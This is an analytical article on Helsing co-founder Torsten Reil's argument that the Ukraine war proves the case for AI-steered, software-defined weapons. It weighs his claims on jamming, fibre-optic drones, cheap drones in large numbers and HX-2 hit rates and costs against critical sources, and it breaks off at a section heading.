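# Torsten Reil on the lessons of the Ukraine war for software-defined warfare

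## Torsten Reil, Helsing and the idea of software-defined warfare

Torsten Reil is the co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich company that makes artificial intelligence for weapons. Since 2024 it has also made strike drones, uncrewed aircraft that destroy a target by flying into it (also called loitering munitions). Helsing supplies Ukraine, and Reil treats the war since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 as the clearest evidence yet for software-defined warfare, in which what a weapon can do and how fast it improves depend more on its software than on the vehicle or airframe that carries it. He concludes that European governments should soon buy large numbers of such weapons, which his company sells.

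Reil made most of this argument in a December 2024 interview with 20VC, an investors' podcast; Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), an automatic summary, gives the outline. Drones spread first, because Ukraine lacked artillery shells and drones could do some of the same work. Reil cited a reported Ukrainian output of 1.5 million FPV drones a year, small cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through an onboard camera. Jamming followed, which drowns out either the satellite signal that tells a drone where it is or the radio link to its operator. Reil spoke of jamming stations every few kilometres along the front. Autonomy makes jamming less effective, because a drone that can navigate or follow a target without a person steering it has less need of either signal. It also lets one operator direct several drones, so an army with enough of them can achieve saturation, which means sending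 more weapons at once than a defence can stop. Because the enemy keeps adapting, the side that improves its software faster ends up ahead.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that jamming makes autonomy necessary, and Helsing sells that autonomy. If drones can get through jamming some other way, large numbers of cheap drones may still beat expensive weapons, but the case for paying an AI company to fly them is much weaker.

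### From simulated creatures to an arms company

Reil worked in biology and video games before he moved into weapons. At Oxford he simulated creatures whose bodies obeyed the laws of physics, and used a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour, to control how they moved. He dropped his doctorate and turned the work into a company, NaturalMotion, when computers were so slow that the idea looked crazy. Film studios and game makers, including the makers of *Grand Theft Auto*, bought the software, but the business grew slowly, and NaturalMotion took the risk of making its own phone games instead. One of them, *CSR Racing*, became a hit. The American games company Zynga later bought NaturalMotion for $527 million, according to Contrary Research.

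Helsing's way of working reflects some of Reil's earlier career. Making a drone steer itself is related to the problem he studied at Oxford, and Helsing also tests its designs heavily in simulation. The company adapted its phrase "Helsing speed" from "Zynga speed". Reil told 20VC that Helsing raised a lot of money at the start and accepted waste for the first six to twelve months in order to grow quickly.

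Reil says he was motivated to start Helsing by Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. As he sees it, Russia met no serious consequences from European and Western governments, and he felt that another such event was only a matter of time. He founded the company in March 2021 with Gundbert Scherf, who had worked in the German defence ministry, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer. By Reil's account, the founders expected two events to galvanise democracies, a Russian invasion of Ukraine and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the Russian invasion came sooner than they had expected.

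That forecast is modest evidence of foresight, because he was recalling it almost three years after the full-scale invasion, and Russia was already massing forces near Ukraine in the spring of 2021. The bet was still risky, since European venture funds at the time "didn't want to touch defence", according to Reil in Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025).

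### From other companies' weapons to its own drones

Helsing began by writing software for weapons that others built. It formed partnerships with Rheinmetall in 2022 and Saab in 2023. Both are prime contractors, meaning large, established arms companies that governments hire to deliver whole weapons programmes. The Rheinmetall partnership fell through in 2024, while Saab became a shareholder.

The best-known result is an upgrade to the Eurofighter jet's electronic warfare, the use of radio and other signals to find, deceive or block an enemy's equipment. Helsing's program for this, Cirra, assesses threats as they appear. In November 2025 Helsing and Saab's German arm signed a contract worth at least €100 million to build Cirra into the aircraft's system over three years, according to Sacra, which researches private companies. For land forces, Helsing wrote Altra, which combines data from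 several reconnaissance drones and passes targets to artillery or strike drones. Helsing aims to use it to shorten the targeting chain, the steps from detecting a target to deciding on an attack and striking.

Reil told 20VC that Helsing went into hardware because some software needs a machine to carry it and because he wanted precise mass, his term for very large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. He said Helsing found Western companies building small numbers of expensive drones, but none that could produce the quantities he wanted, so it decided to build the drones itself.

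The gap Reil describes was in the countries to Ukraine's west. Ukrainian workshops were already making drones by the million, according to the figure he cited in the same interview, and Ukrainian manufacturers build Helsing's first model, the HF-1, which has a plywood fuselage.

Helsing designed the HX-2, which it announced days before the interview, and builds it in its own factory. The drone has four wings in an X and a range of up to 100 kilometres. It can carry about five kilograms of explosive and navigate by stored map data when satellite navigation fails. Germany paid for 4,000 HF-1s for Ukraine, and in early 2025 Helsing agreed to supply 6,000 HX-2s as well. *Reportažas iš slaptos dronų gamyklos* (Walt, 2026) reports on a visit to the factory, which is at a secret location in southern Germany. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) follows a Ukrainian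 crew preparing an HX-2 for a mission. How well either model performs at the front is disputed.

Helsing has since expanded well beyond cheap drones. Its products include an underwater glider, the SG-1 Fathom, and the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft of about four tonnes that it wants in service by 2029. In October 2026 it added Contra, an air-defence system in which AI controls the interceptors (Safronov, 2026, *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System*). In November it launched Clarity, a rival to Maven, the military data and targeting software of the American company Palantir. Industriemagazin's *Helsing gegen Palantir* presents this expansion as a start-up turning into a new arms group, which is roughly the kind of company Reil set out to challenge.

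### What Helsing stands to gain

Reil profits if governments accept his reading of the war. In July 2026 Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, and attributed investor demand to confidence in "AI-driven and software-defined defence technology". Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* calls it Europe's best-funded defence technology start-up. Helsing raised €8.5 million in its seed round in 2021. Later that year Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify and now Helsing's co-chairman, invested €100 million through his investment firm, Prima Materia.

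After investors funded Helsing, Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, gave the company a first HX-2 contract worth €269 million in February 2026, according to Sacra, under a framework that originally allowed for up to €1.46 billion.

Helsing also markets itself as European-owned. In July 2025 it said EU investors held 80% of the company. A year later, in its announcement after a funding round that included Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase and Canada's state pension fund, it described itself only as "predominantly European-owned".

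None of this makes Reil's argument wrong. He has seen more of the drone war's engineering than most commentators, and he spent years working on the idea before it was fashionable. But his numbers still need support from other sources. For instance, he told 20VC that software multiplies a weapon's capabilities tenfold, but the summary of the interview gives no measurement to support that figure.

### The inverted triangle and where the idea comes from

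Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) describes the approach to software-defined warfare that Reil and Scherf presented to journalists in Munich in July 2025. They call it inverting the capability triangle. A traditional arms maker starts with the platform, meaning the tank, ship or aircraft, makes it as capable as it can, and adds software late to support it. The inverted approach starts with sensors and autonomy, which supply the effect and the speed, and uses the platform to carry them.

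In practice this means moving complexity from hardware into code. Simpler hardware is easier to build in quantity, and building in quantity lowers the price. Helsing's staff showed the journalists a drone frame that takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting the motors and electronics. The Fathom takes the same approach, combining a simple glider of a kind already common in commercial use with a program called Lura that picks out vessels by their sound.

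The same code can also run on different machines. Köhler said that the engine running Helsing's AI models in the Eurofighter programme is the same one that runs on a small drone. Software can train faster than a person, too. Stephanie Lingemann, who leads the company's air work, said an AI pilot can log a million flight hours in 72 hours of training, against roughly 5,000 in a human pilot's whole career. The AI's hours are simulated, and their value depends on how closely the simulator matches real air combat. In 2025, Helsing's AI flew a Saab Gripen fighter against a crewed one, but the trial did not settle which was better.

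The triangle describes Helsing's HX-2 well but fits its work on the Eurofighter less well. The Eurofighter is an exquisite platform, a costly, complex weapon that governments buy in small numbers, and Helsing's software makes the old triangle more valuable without inverting it. Reil sees no conflict, because he expects software to improve old and new weapons alike. But the claim that software matters more is separate from the claim that expensive platforms matter less, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

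Helsing did not originate the phrase or the idea. Radio engineers were using the term "software-defined radio" by the 1990s, when code took over tuning and filtering that had needed dedicated circuits, and carmakers later borrowed the expression. Reil also draws on the car industry when he warns of a "Tesla moment", in which established arms companies miss the shift to software and autonomy as carmakers once did.

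In 2022 Nand Mulchandani and Jack Shanahan, who had both led the Pentagon's AI centre, published *Software-Defined Warfare*, which urged the US military to build its systems the way commercial technology firms do. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, followed in 2023 with *Software-defined Defence*. Its central idea is to separate software from hardware so that armed forces can upgrade one without replacing the other. Much of the change it proposes is in how the armed forces organise, handle data and buy equipment. Reil's version is narrower and more combative. He starts with a weapon that an enemy is jamming, and he also predicts which weapons will lose.

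Like Reil, David Petraeus, the retired American general and former CIA director, has argued from the war in Ukraine that uncrewed systems will move from remote pilots to algorithms, and that the speed of adaptation matters as much as the equipment. Petraeus is a partner at the investment firm KKR, so he too has some connection to the business.

The idea has reached European Union policy, where it meets more doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, warns that the EU's flagship defence projects show the danger of "moving fast with no strategic vision". It also asks how human judgement and accountability will hold once AI systems act at machine speed. Scherf said at the Munich event that deterrence "is only credible if you can move fast".

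### The public record

Reil has made his case in parts, across interviews, talks and occasional social media posts. The list below gives the main ones in date order.

- **Autumn 2023.** After a $223 million funding round Reil appears on a podcast, Visionaries Club's *In the eye of the storm*, to discuss AI, its hype and its effect on society.
- **11 December 2024.** The 20VC interview with Harry Stebbings. The host's own page, 20VC's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), lists among its topics why Reil thinks the future of war is "contactless" and why he considers ambition, more than capital, to be Europe's biggest problem.
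- **18 February 2025.** Reil posts on X that 100,000 HX-2s would deter a land invasion of Europe "once and for all", and that Helsing stands ready to make them. Wccftech's *Helsing claims its HX-2 AI drones would deter a land invasion* treats the post as marketing, which it plainly was, though it is also his boldest statement about what numbers can do.
- **March 2025.** John Thornhill interviews him for the *Financial Times* under the headline "We have to be prepared".
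- **July 2025.** Helsing's first press day, in Munich. Besides the triangle, Reil argues that companies cannot wait for governments to fund research. He says Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year, stores most of them, and probably does not intend them for Ukraine.
- **October 2025.** At the Resilience Conference, a defence technology event, he says larger budgets leave more money for technologies "that we know now work in Ukraine". He also wants Europe to decide for itself how much autonomy in weapons it will accept.
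- **21 October 2025.** At the Bloomberg Tech Summit in London he says that about 80% of Europe's defence start-ups "probably won't make it", as Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025) records. The warning is candid, and the consolidation he predicts would suit the largest firm in the field.
- **20 February 2026.** He discusses the CA-1's maiden flight in an interview that Table.Media's *Helsing* (2026) introduces.

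Several remarks that sound like Reil's were made by other people. Scherf was the guest on FT Tech Tonic's *Future weapons* (2025), also with Thornhill, and he speaks in Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* of technology with 10 or 100 times more impact than the resources that go into it. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, who shared the stage with Reil at the Resilience Conference, said there that "traditional systems just don't do it anymore". She is a managing director of General Catalyst, one of Helsing's investors, and sits on Helsing's board.

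At the press day, Simon Brünjes, Helsing's head of land systems, gave the company's clearest statement on human approval, the rule that a person must authorise each attack. Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* gives his title as vice-president of sales. Brünjes said Helsing had chosen to keep a person in the decision, and added that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be "a different question".

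## Jamming and the case for AI on the drone

Reil's case for putting AI on drones starts with jamming. Jamming can cut off a remotely piloted drone's satellite positioning, so that it drifts off course, or its radio link, so that nobody can steer it.

Evidence from the war supports his account of the problem, but whether AI is the best solution is harder to establish. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French think tank Ifri, describes how jammers shrank during 2023 from truck-mounted systems weighing several tons to personal devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. The study, which draws partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, also reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, from 70% to 6% that year.

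### How the AI stands in for each signal

To replace the satellite signal, the drone works out its position by matching camera images to a stored map. The HX-2 uses a downward-facing camera for this, according to Odessa Journal. This leaves a jammer no signal to block, but the camera needs a clear view of ground that still looks like the map. When DW accompanied a Ukrainian HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew broke off the test. DW does not attribute the trouble to the map-matching, though the crew credited better weather when a later flight hit a truck.

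Target-following software can let a drone complete its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link after the operator has picked a target. The operator picks the target in the camera picture, and the software tracks it from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Simple trackers follow a patch of contrast and need no training. More advanced ones use machine learning to tell one type of object from another, which helps them keep track of a target in a cluttered scene. Helsing's Simon Brünjes told journalists that once the company's system has locked on, it stays locked "despite all enemy countermeasures in the electromagnetic spectrum".

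Simple trackers are awkward for Helsing, because an army could accept everything Reil says about jamming and still buy its autonomy from another company. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, basic computer vision currently outperforms more complex AI in the final approach, because it is faster and runs on cheaper hardware. Their source is a company that makes such guidance systems, so the claim deserves some caution. Helsing does face competition, though. Macaulay (2025), in *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov*, reports that more than 100 Ukrainian companies are developing drones with machine vision, and that one of them, Vyriy Drone, has a low-cost system that runs on off-the-shelf cameras and computers.

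### How many drones use it, and what it does to hit rates

Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, told Macaulay that his ministry ultimately wanted machine vision and AI on "100%" of front-line drones. He gave no figure for how many already had it. By then the government's defence technology cluster, Brave1, had registered over 300 AI-based innovations, and the military was using more than 70 of them. Those figures count products, so they don't show how many drones had AI.

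Kostiuk and colleagues give no share either. Counting is difficult partly because people in Ukraine call any platform with basic autonomous functions "autonomous", so a drone that holds a lock for a few seconds could be counted with one that finds its own way to the target.

They report that even modest navigation and aiming software achieved higher hit rates than purely manual control in 2024, against both moving vehicles and entrenched positions, but they don't give a figure for the improvement. This shows that autonomy helps, but not that it brings anything close to the tenfold gain Reil has claimed for software in general.

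They do come close to Reil's view in expecting the advantage to go to whichever side first applies AI to drones on a mass scale. They describe a more modest role for AI today, in which it speeds up data processing and takes some of the load off pilots in the most dangerous part of the flight, while people keep control of the decision to kill.

### The cable that needs no AI

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming with a much simpler technology. The drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries the pictures and commands, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect. The pilot can keep a stable picture even when flying just above the ground, along a trench or inside a building.

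Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia ramped up production from November 2024, the month before Reil's interview. A year later Fedorov called the drones Ukraine's second priority, after defence against Russian glide bombs, and was cagey about how far Ukraine had caught up with Russia.

The spread of these drones is the best evidence against treating AI as the decisive layer, because they overcome jamming with a human pilot in charge throughout. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and each drone still needs a pilot. The main limit is range, which Kostiuk and colleagues put at 10 to 25 kilometres for Russian models, with some reports of 50 or even 65. Helsing advertises a range of up to 100 kilometres for the HX-2.

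For longer flights, some drones use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which also requires no AI but doesn't work everywhere. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an anonymous defence industry source who said that Ukrainian units near the Russian border increasingly wanted the HX-2 for areas without Starlink signals. According to the source, some units praised it for reaching targets near Donetsk that other drones could not. The source stressed independence from Starlink as the selling point, so the HX-2's appeal may come partly from its protected radio link and partly from its AI.

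Reil's argument that jamming calls for autonomy is thus strongest for targets beyond the reach of a fibre-optic cable and outside dependable satellite coverage. These include many of the important targets in the war, such as the supply routes that the HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk had orders to attack. The argument doesn't apply to most of the fighting close to the front line, where a pilot can often hit the target with a drone controlled by cable.

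### One operator, several drones

Reil forecast in December 2024 that one operator would control several drones as early as 2025. Ukrainian units have since done this on a small scale. Those using software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, typically fly three to eight drones at a time. The drones coordinate their routes, roles and timing, which reduces the operator's workload. Swarmer trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions.

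Soldiers at the front remain cautious, however, and Kostiuk and colleagues still class swarming as experimental. Swarming drones cost more, their networks become saturated, and they need reliable communications to work together. That need complicates Reil's argument, because the jamming that makes autonomy attractive also disrupts the links between drones.

Helsing had similar plans for its Altra software. In 2025 Janes described how Altra would plan a swarm and teams from a reconnaissance company would launch it. But the HX-2 crew that DW met in 2026 had a pilot, a navigator, a technician and an electrician all working on one drone. Reil was right about what would become possible in 2025, but it has not become normal.

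### The field record of the HF-1 and HX-2

Accounts of Ukraine's orders conflict, mostly because some confuse the two models. The first 4,000 drones were HF-1s, according to DW. Some accounts call them HX-2s, but that order dates from September 2024, before Helsing had unveiled the HX-2. The 6,000 HX-2s were additional, bringing the total to 10,000.

Deliveries are less clear. Odessa Journal put output at over 450 HX-2s a month in 2025 and said it could rise to 1,000. In January 2026, Helsing said it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine. At 450 a month, 6,000 drones would take more than 13 months to build.

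The first serious public criticism came in April 2025, when Bloomberg reported allegations that Helsing's drones were overpriced and its software glitchy. Former employees, investors and military experts raised concerns about the technology's reliability and the company's business practices. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of a Ukrainian unit, later told DW that the HF-1 had performed poorly at first, but that the manufacturer had responded to feedback and the drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets in the Pokrovsk area.

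In January 2026 Bloomberg published a more specific report about the HX-2, based on an internal German military presentation and five people familiar with the drones' performance. UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* summarises the findings. Several drones had failed to take off in front-line tests. The HX-2 was supposed to use AI to navigate, find targets and make the final approach, but the tested drones lacked some of these functions. Jamming also cut the connection between drone and operator. The setbacks reduced Ukrainian demand, and Germany, which pays for the drones, did not plan another order until Ukraine showed interest, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

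These findings count against Helsing more than against Reil's theory. He predicts that jamming will defeat drones that rely on their operators, and it did. But the AI that was supposed to prevent this was partly missing from a drone Helsing had announced the year before.

Helsing (2026) replied on the day the report appeared, saying that more than six Ukrainian units had asked to order the HX-2, that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved it for front-line use. It also denied that the drone had a high failure rate at take-off. The two sides may disagree less about orders than it seems, since individual units can ask for a drone while the authorities that place and fund the contracts hold back. The dispute over performance is harder to settle. Helsing called the hit rate of the first front-line flights "encouraging" but did not answer when DW asked for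 the current rate at the end of April.

Others have supplied figures. Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises a German newspaper's report on a Ukrainian document about the HX-2, which attributed most misses to technical faults such as unstable video and few to Russian air defences. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, covers leaked results from a German trial, and razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* covers a later exercise. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* describes the most favourable account from the front, a video in which soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade give their own estimate.

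| Setting | HX-2 result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trial at Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | UNITED24 Media |
| Front line, Ukraine, 2025 | 5 hits in 14 cases | Militarnyi |
| Exercise in Lithuania, 2026 | 15 of 17 targets hit | razomua.media |
| Trial in Portugal, September–October 2026 | "100% strike rate", according to Helsing | Rozouvan |
| 59th Brigade, Ukraine | About 80% of launched drones hit, according to soldiers | DraftIDF |

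With only fourteen cases, the true rate for the second row could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%. Even 61% is well below the training-ground results. The soldiers' figure of 80% is closer to those results, but it comes from a promotional-style video, without a count of flights.

The Portuguese trial included moving targets and complete satellite jamming. That is a proper test of navigation, but the trouble people reported from Ukraine was with the operator's link. A trial organiser also may not change jamming methods the way a Russian unit does.

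Reports on Helsing's HX-2 were more favorable by late 2026. The industry source who spoke to Rozouvan said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of missions with the drone since October 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Helsing's statement to DW, in a July 2026 article, that the HX-2 had not flown at the front in sufficient numbers for a fundamental assessment. Both can be true if most of the missions took place over the summer, but then the drone has had only a few months of heavy use. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) also reports rising demand, along with doubts about whether Helsing can produce enough.

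In Germany, the HX-2 and the Virtus, a rival drone from the German company Stark, both passed live-fire trials in November. Höller (2026) reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. The trials covered the final approach and the warhead, and neither drone had yet completed qualification.

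### Who approves the attack when the link fails

Human approval also depends on the radio link. According to Resilience Media, Brünjes said at Helsing's press day in July 2025 that if the company's drones lose contact, they abort the attack and return to the last point where they had contact with the command post. A person then has to decide again. He said he had seen targets near the front line that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and that he wanted a human to make the decision in such places.

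Taken literally, this rule would lose much of the intended benefit of autonomy, because an enemy could send the drone back just by cutting the link, without shooting it down or confusing its navigation. But the crew that DW met said the HX-2 can pick out a target by itself and carry on autonomously once the pilot has confirmed it.

The most likely explanation is that the abort rule applies only until a person approves the target, and that an approved attack goes ahead even if the link then fails. Brünjes's remark that the lock survives jamming fits this explanation. Alternatively, Helsing may have changed the rule in the months between the two accounts.

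If the drone needs human approval to attack, jamming can still prevent the attack by cutting the link before approval is given. Approving sooner, while the connection is good, makes the drone harder to stop by jamming, but the decision is less well informed because more can change at the target before the drone arrives. A civilian car may have pulled up, or another drone may have already destroyed the target, which the crew's commander said the HX-2 cannot detect. A fibre-optic drone avoids this problem within its range because the pilot can watch the target and turn away until the last moment.

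Brünjes treated full-scale war differently because an army that insists on human approval could lose to an enemy that does not. He said that removing this step was technically possible, and that the ethical questions deserved attention but were not worth losing a war over.

Reil wants democracies to set their own limits on autonomy, even though their adversaries may accept fewer, and he cites this as a reason to build weapons in Europe. Helsing's ethics statement particularly emphasizes choosing which democracies the company works with.

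Reil's argument about jamming weighs against a strict limit on autonomy. He expects the operator's link to the drone to fail, and human approval depends on that link. If jamming prevents the operator from confirming a target, an army must either give up the attack or let the software choose. Kostiuk and colleagues would still keep a person in the decision. They argue that no legal framework yet exists for machine responsibility, so a human operator must remain accountable for lethal force.

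## Cheap drones in large numbers against expensive weapons

One reason Reil wants drones to steer themselves is that an army could then use a great many at once. He gives the example of a tank that costs millions, which one to three strike drones may destroy. If a defence stops one drone, the attacker sends five. Sustaining such attacks takes "precise mass", a phrase that Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, had already used in *Foreign Affairs* in autumn 2024, shortly before Reil's interview with 20VC. Horowitz also says in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Autonomous Ukraine* that the war revealed an "era of mass in warfare".

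Helsing put less weight on numbers in early 2023, when it wrote in a blog post, *Lessons from Ukraine*, that "speed is the new mass". It accepted that mass still mattered, but argued that better information could beat larger numbers and that AI on smaller, more agile platforms would dominate "static mass" by ten to one. By December 2024 Reil was calling for tens of thousands of strike drones.

The war had changed in the meantime. In June 2023 a Munich Security Conference report put Ukraine's drone losses at about 10,000 a month. By February 2026 around 10,000 drones were being used in Ukraine every day, according to Defence Industry Europe's *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement*. Helsing had also moved from software into drones, so each lesson suited what the company was selling at the time.

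### How saturation works

If each drone independently has a chance p of destroying its target, all n drones fail with chance (1−p)^n, so at least one succeeds with chance 1−(1−p)^n. The table uses an invented p of 0.2, and its last column adds an invented countermeasure that defeats the whole group half the time.

| Drones sent | Chance of at least one success | Same, with a shared countermeasure |
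|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 24% |
| 5 | 67% | 34% |
| 10 | 89% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 49% |

The middle column shows Reil's argument that a mediocre weapon becomes a reliable one if an army can afford ten. His argument is stronger still against a defence with limited ammunition. A launcher that carries four missiles and never misses will shoot down the first four drones, but it will have no missiles left for the fifth. Russian units near Pokrovsk already attack Ukrainian supply routes with three to five drones at a time.

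In the last column, no number of drones lifts the chance above 50%. Jamming can work like this, because drones with the same radio and software tend to fail together. Sending more of the same drone does little against such a defence, but mixing types helps. If an army sends two kinds of drone, and a separate countermeasure stops each kind half the time, the maximum chance rises to 75%. Reil's remedy is to make every drone harder to jam, which raises the maximum as long as the enemy doesn't find a weakness that all the drones share.

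A success rate of 20% is at least plausible. *The war Rheinmetall thinks it's fighting* (Biggs, 2026) quotes a post by Oleksandr Yakovenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker TAF, in which he counted 819,737 confirmed strikes by Ukrainian drones in 2025. That is about 2,250 a day, or a little over a fifth of the 10,000 drones in daily use. The comparison is rough, since the 10,000 may include reconnaissance drones and Russian ones.

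Reil's figure of one to three drones per tank implies a better rate, of at least a third. A sergeant told DW that the HF-1's rate near Pokrovsk was more than 50%, which would meet it. The HX-2's five hits in fourteen would barely meet it, and only if every hit destroyed a tank.

### Contactless war

Reil concludes that war will become "contactless", with machines finding and striking targets at a distance while opposing soldiers seldom meet. The best evidence is the growth of the kill zone, the strip along the front where drones threaten anything that moves. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) cites Ukrainian sources who put the zone's depth at 500 metres to two kilometres in 2024 and at least ten kilometres in 2025. A Ukrainian soldier said vehicles within five kilometres of the front were as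 "good as finished". Another said troops walked up to 14 kilometres to bring supplies forward, because using a car was close to suicidal. In July 2025 the government temporarily barred civilians from stretches of a highway that runs 25 to 54 kilometres from the front.

People still fight at close quarters. Russian soldiers near Pokrovsk attack in groups of two or three with drone support, and Ukrainian infantry stay in their positions for long periods because replacing them is dangerous. Drones have emptied the roads behind the front more than they have emptied the trenches. That could change as robots take over more of the soldiers' work. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, says in UNITED24 Media's *Five Shaheds Had One Mission* that ground robots already evacuate the wounded and deliver supplies, and he expects armed ones to seize positions.

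Russia extended the zone partly with fibre-optic drones and radio relays, neither of which needs AI. This supports Reil's point about numbers more than his point about software. It also shows that both sides can apply his lesson. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia's allies, above all China, helped it produce better drones in large numbers, and those drones helped it advance. A European army with precise mass would probably face an enemy that had it too.

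### What Helsing's drones cost

The HX-2 is cheap compared with a tank. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that Germany's first order covers 4,300 drones for about €270 million, or roughly €63,000 each. At that price, ten HX-2s would cost about €630,000, while a tank costs millions. The real price per drone may be lower, because the sum may also pay for ground equipment and training. The number of drones is also uncertain, because officials blacked it out in the documents that Resilience Media describes.

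Its German rivals appear to cost about twice as much. Stark is to supply 2,200 Virtus drones for the same sum, or about €123,000 each. According to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army's Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, Rheinmetall's first order is for around 2,500 drones at almost €300 million, which works out at about €120,000 each.

By the standards of the war, though, the HX-2 is expensive. Russia's Lancet, a strike drone with a range of 70 to 110 kilometres, costs about $35,000. Ukrainian sources told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian forces were using it less than the simpler Molniya, probably because of that price and a shortage of trained operators. A Ukrainian interviewee makes a related complaint about the Virtus in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. He argues that a drone that flies 100 kilometres should carry 20 to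 30 kilograms of explosive, and that Ukraine has much cheaper and far more powerful options. The HX-2 has the same advertised range as the Virtus and a similar payload.

Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* gives Ukrainian soldier Oleksandr Karpyuk's estimate that the plywood HF-1 cost €16,700 and a similar drone no more than €2,200. Helsing's partner Terminal Autonomy had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. Simon Brünjes of Helsing denied that the price was as high as Karpyuk estimated but gave no other figure. He said that drones with the company's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost.

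If Karpyuk is right, an army could buy seven ordinary drones for the price of one HF-1. At the invented 20% success rate, seven drones have a 79% chance of at least one success, so an HF-1 would have to succeed about four times in five to be worth its price. This is Reil's argument for numbers, and here it counts against his company's drone. His best answer is that the seven ordinary drones need skilled pilots and that one jammer may stop them all. Pilots are scarce. In *From tanks to drones*, Captain Oleksandr Voitko, deputy commander of a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Urbancik and Müller that the number of trained pilots matters as well as the number of drones, and that he doubted Germany had many such pilots.

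### Tanks, artillery and missiles

Many people fighting the war agree with Reil about tanks. Beskrestnov says an armoured vehicle at the front will probably survive only minutes, although fog still allows a quick dash to the line and back. Corporal Dmytro Zhluktenko, who analyses combat lessons in Voitko's regiment, said he had seen one tank on the battlefield in the past year. In *Episode 128*, a podcast from the Royal United Services Institute in London, David Petraeus says that at the front, drones account for nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded and traditional armoured manoeuvre has effectively stopped. According to the episode's summary, Ukraine produces around eight million drones a year, more than five times the 1.5 million FPV drones that Reil cited in 2024, though the larger figure may include other types.

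Tanks may be absent because drones have made them useless, or because commanders are saving them until they can protect them better. Reil himself says that Russia puts most of its new and refurbished tanks into storage.

Armin Papperger, the chief executive of Rheinmetall, has called it "nonsense" that future wars will be fought exclusively with drones. Reil doesn't go that far, and Helsing is developing a four-tonne combat aircraft. The two men disagree about how much of a budget should go to heavy weapons. Papperger weakened his case by telling *The Atlantic* that Ukrainian drones involved no technological breakthrough and that "housewives with 3D printers" made many of them. Rheinmetall later apologised. Biggs, who is strongly critical of Papperger, suggests that incumbents defend tanks because their revenue depends on them. The suspicion is fair, but it applies equally to a drone company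 that predicts the end of tanks, and Rheinmetall now sells strike drones too.

Nick Reynolds, who researches land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute, gives a better defence of armour in the institute's *Inside the Swedish factory helping to re-arm Europe*. He accepts that technology to protect vehicles from drones "has lagged behind", but says armies now understand the problem and are investing heavily in solving it. If he is right, the tank's weakness today is a poor guide to the next decade, when tanks ordered now will be in service. hartpunkt's *Voraussetzungen für den erfolgreichen Einsatz der Panzerwaffe im Zeitalter der Drohnenkriegsführung* (2025) goes further, arguing that drones, properly introduced, will strengthen tank forces.

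Germany is buying both tanks and drones for its armoured brigade in Lithuania. The brigade is due to receive 123 Leopard 2A8 tanks by 2027, and Höller reports that the army plans to start equipping it with strike drones that year.

The case for artillery and missiles is that they can do things small drones cannot. A drone that carries a few kilograms of explosive can hit the trucks crossing a bridge but can't bring the bridge down. In 2022 Ukraine used American HIMARS rocket launchers to deny Russia the use of the Antonivsky Bridge near Kherson. Russia has used drones to find Ukrainian training grounds and ballistic missiles to strike them.

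Beskrestnov is as dismissive of tanks as anyone, but when asked where he would first invest an unlimited budget, he chose anti-aircraft missile systems and radar. He said Ukraine lacks both and small workshops can't make them. He evidently thinks an expensive weapon can still be what an army needs most, so the tank's troubles don't show that expensive weapons in general are losing.

### When the defence is cheap too

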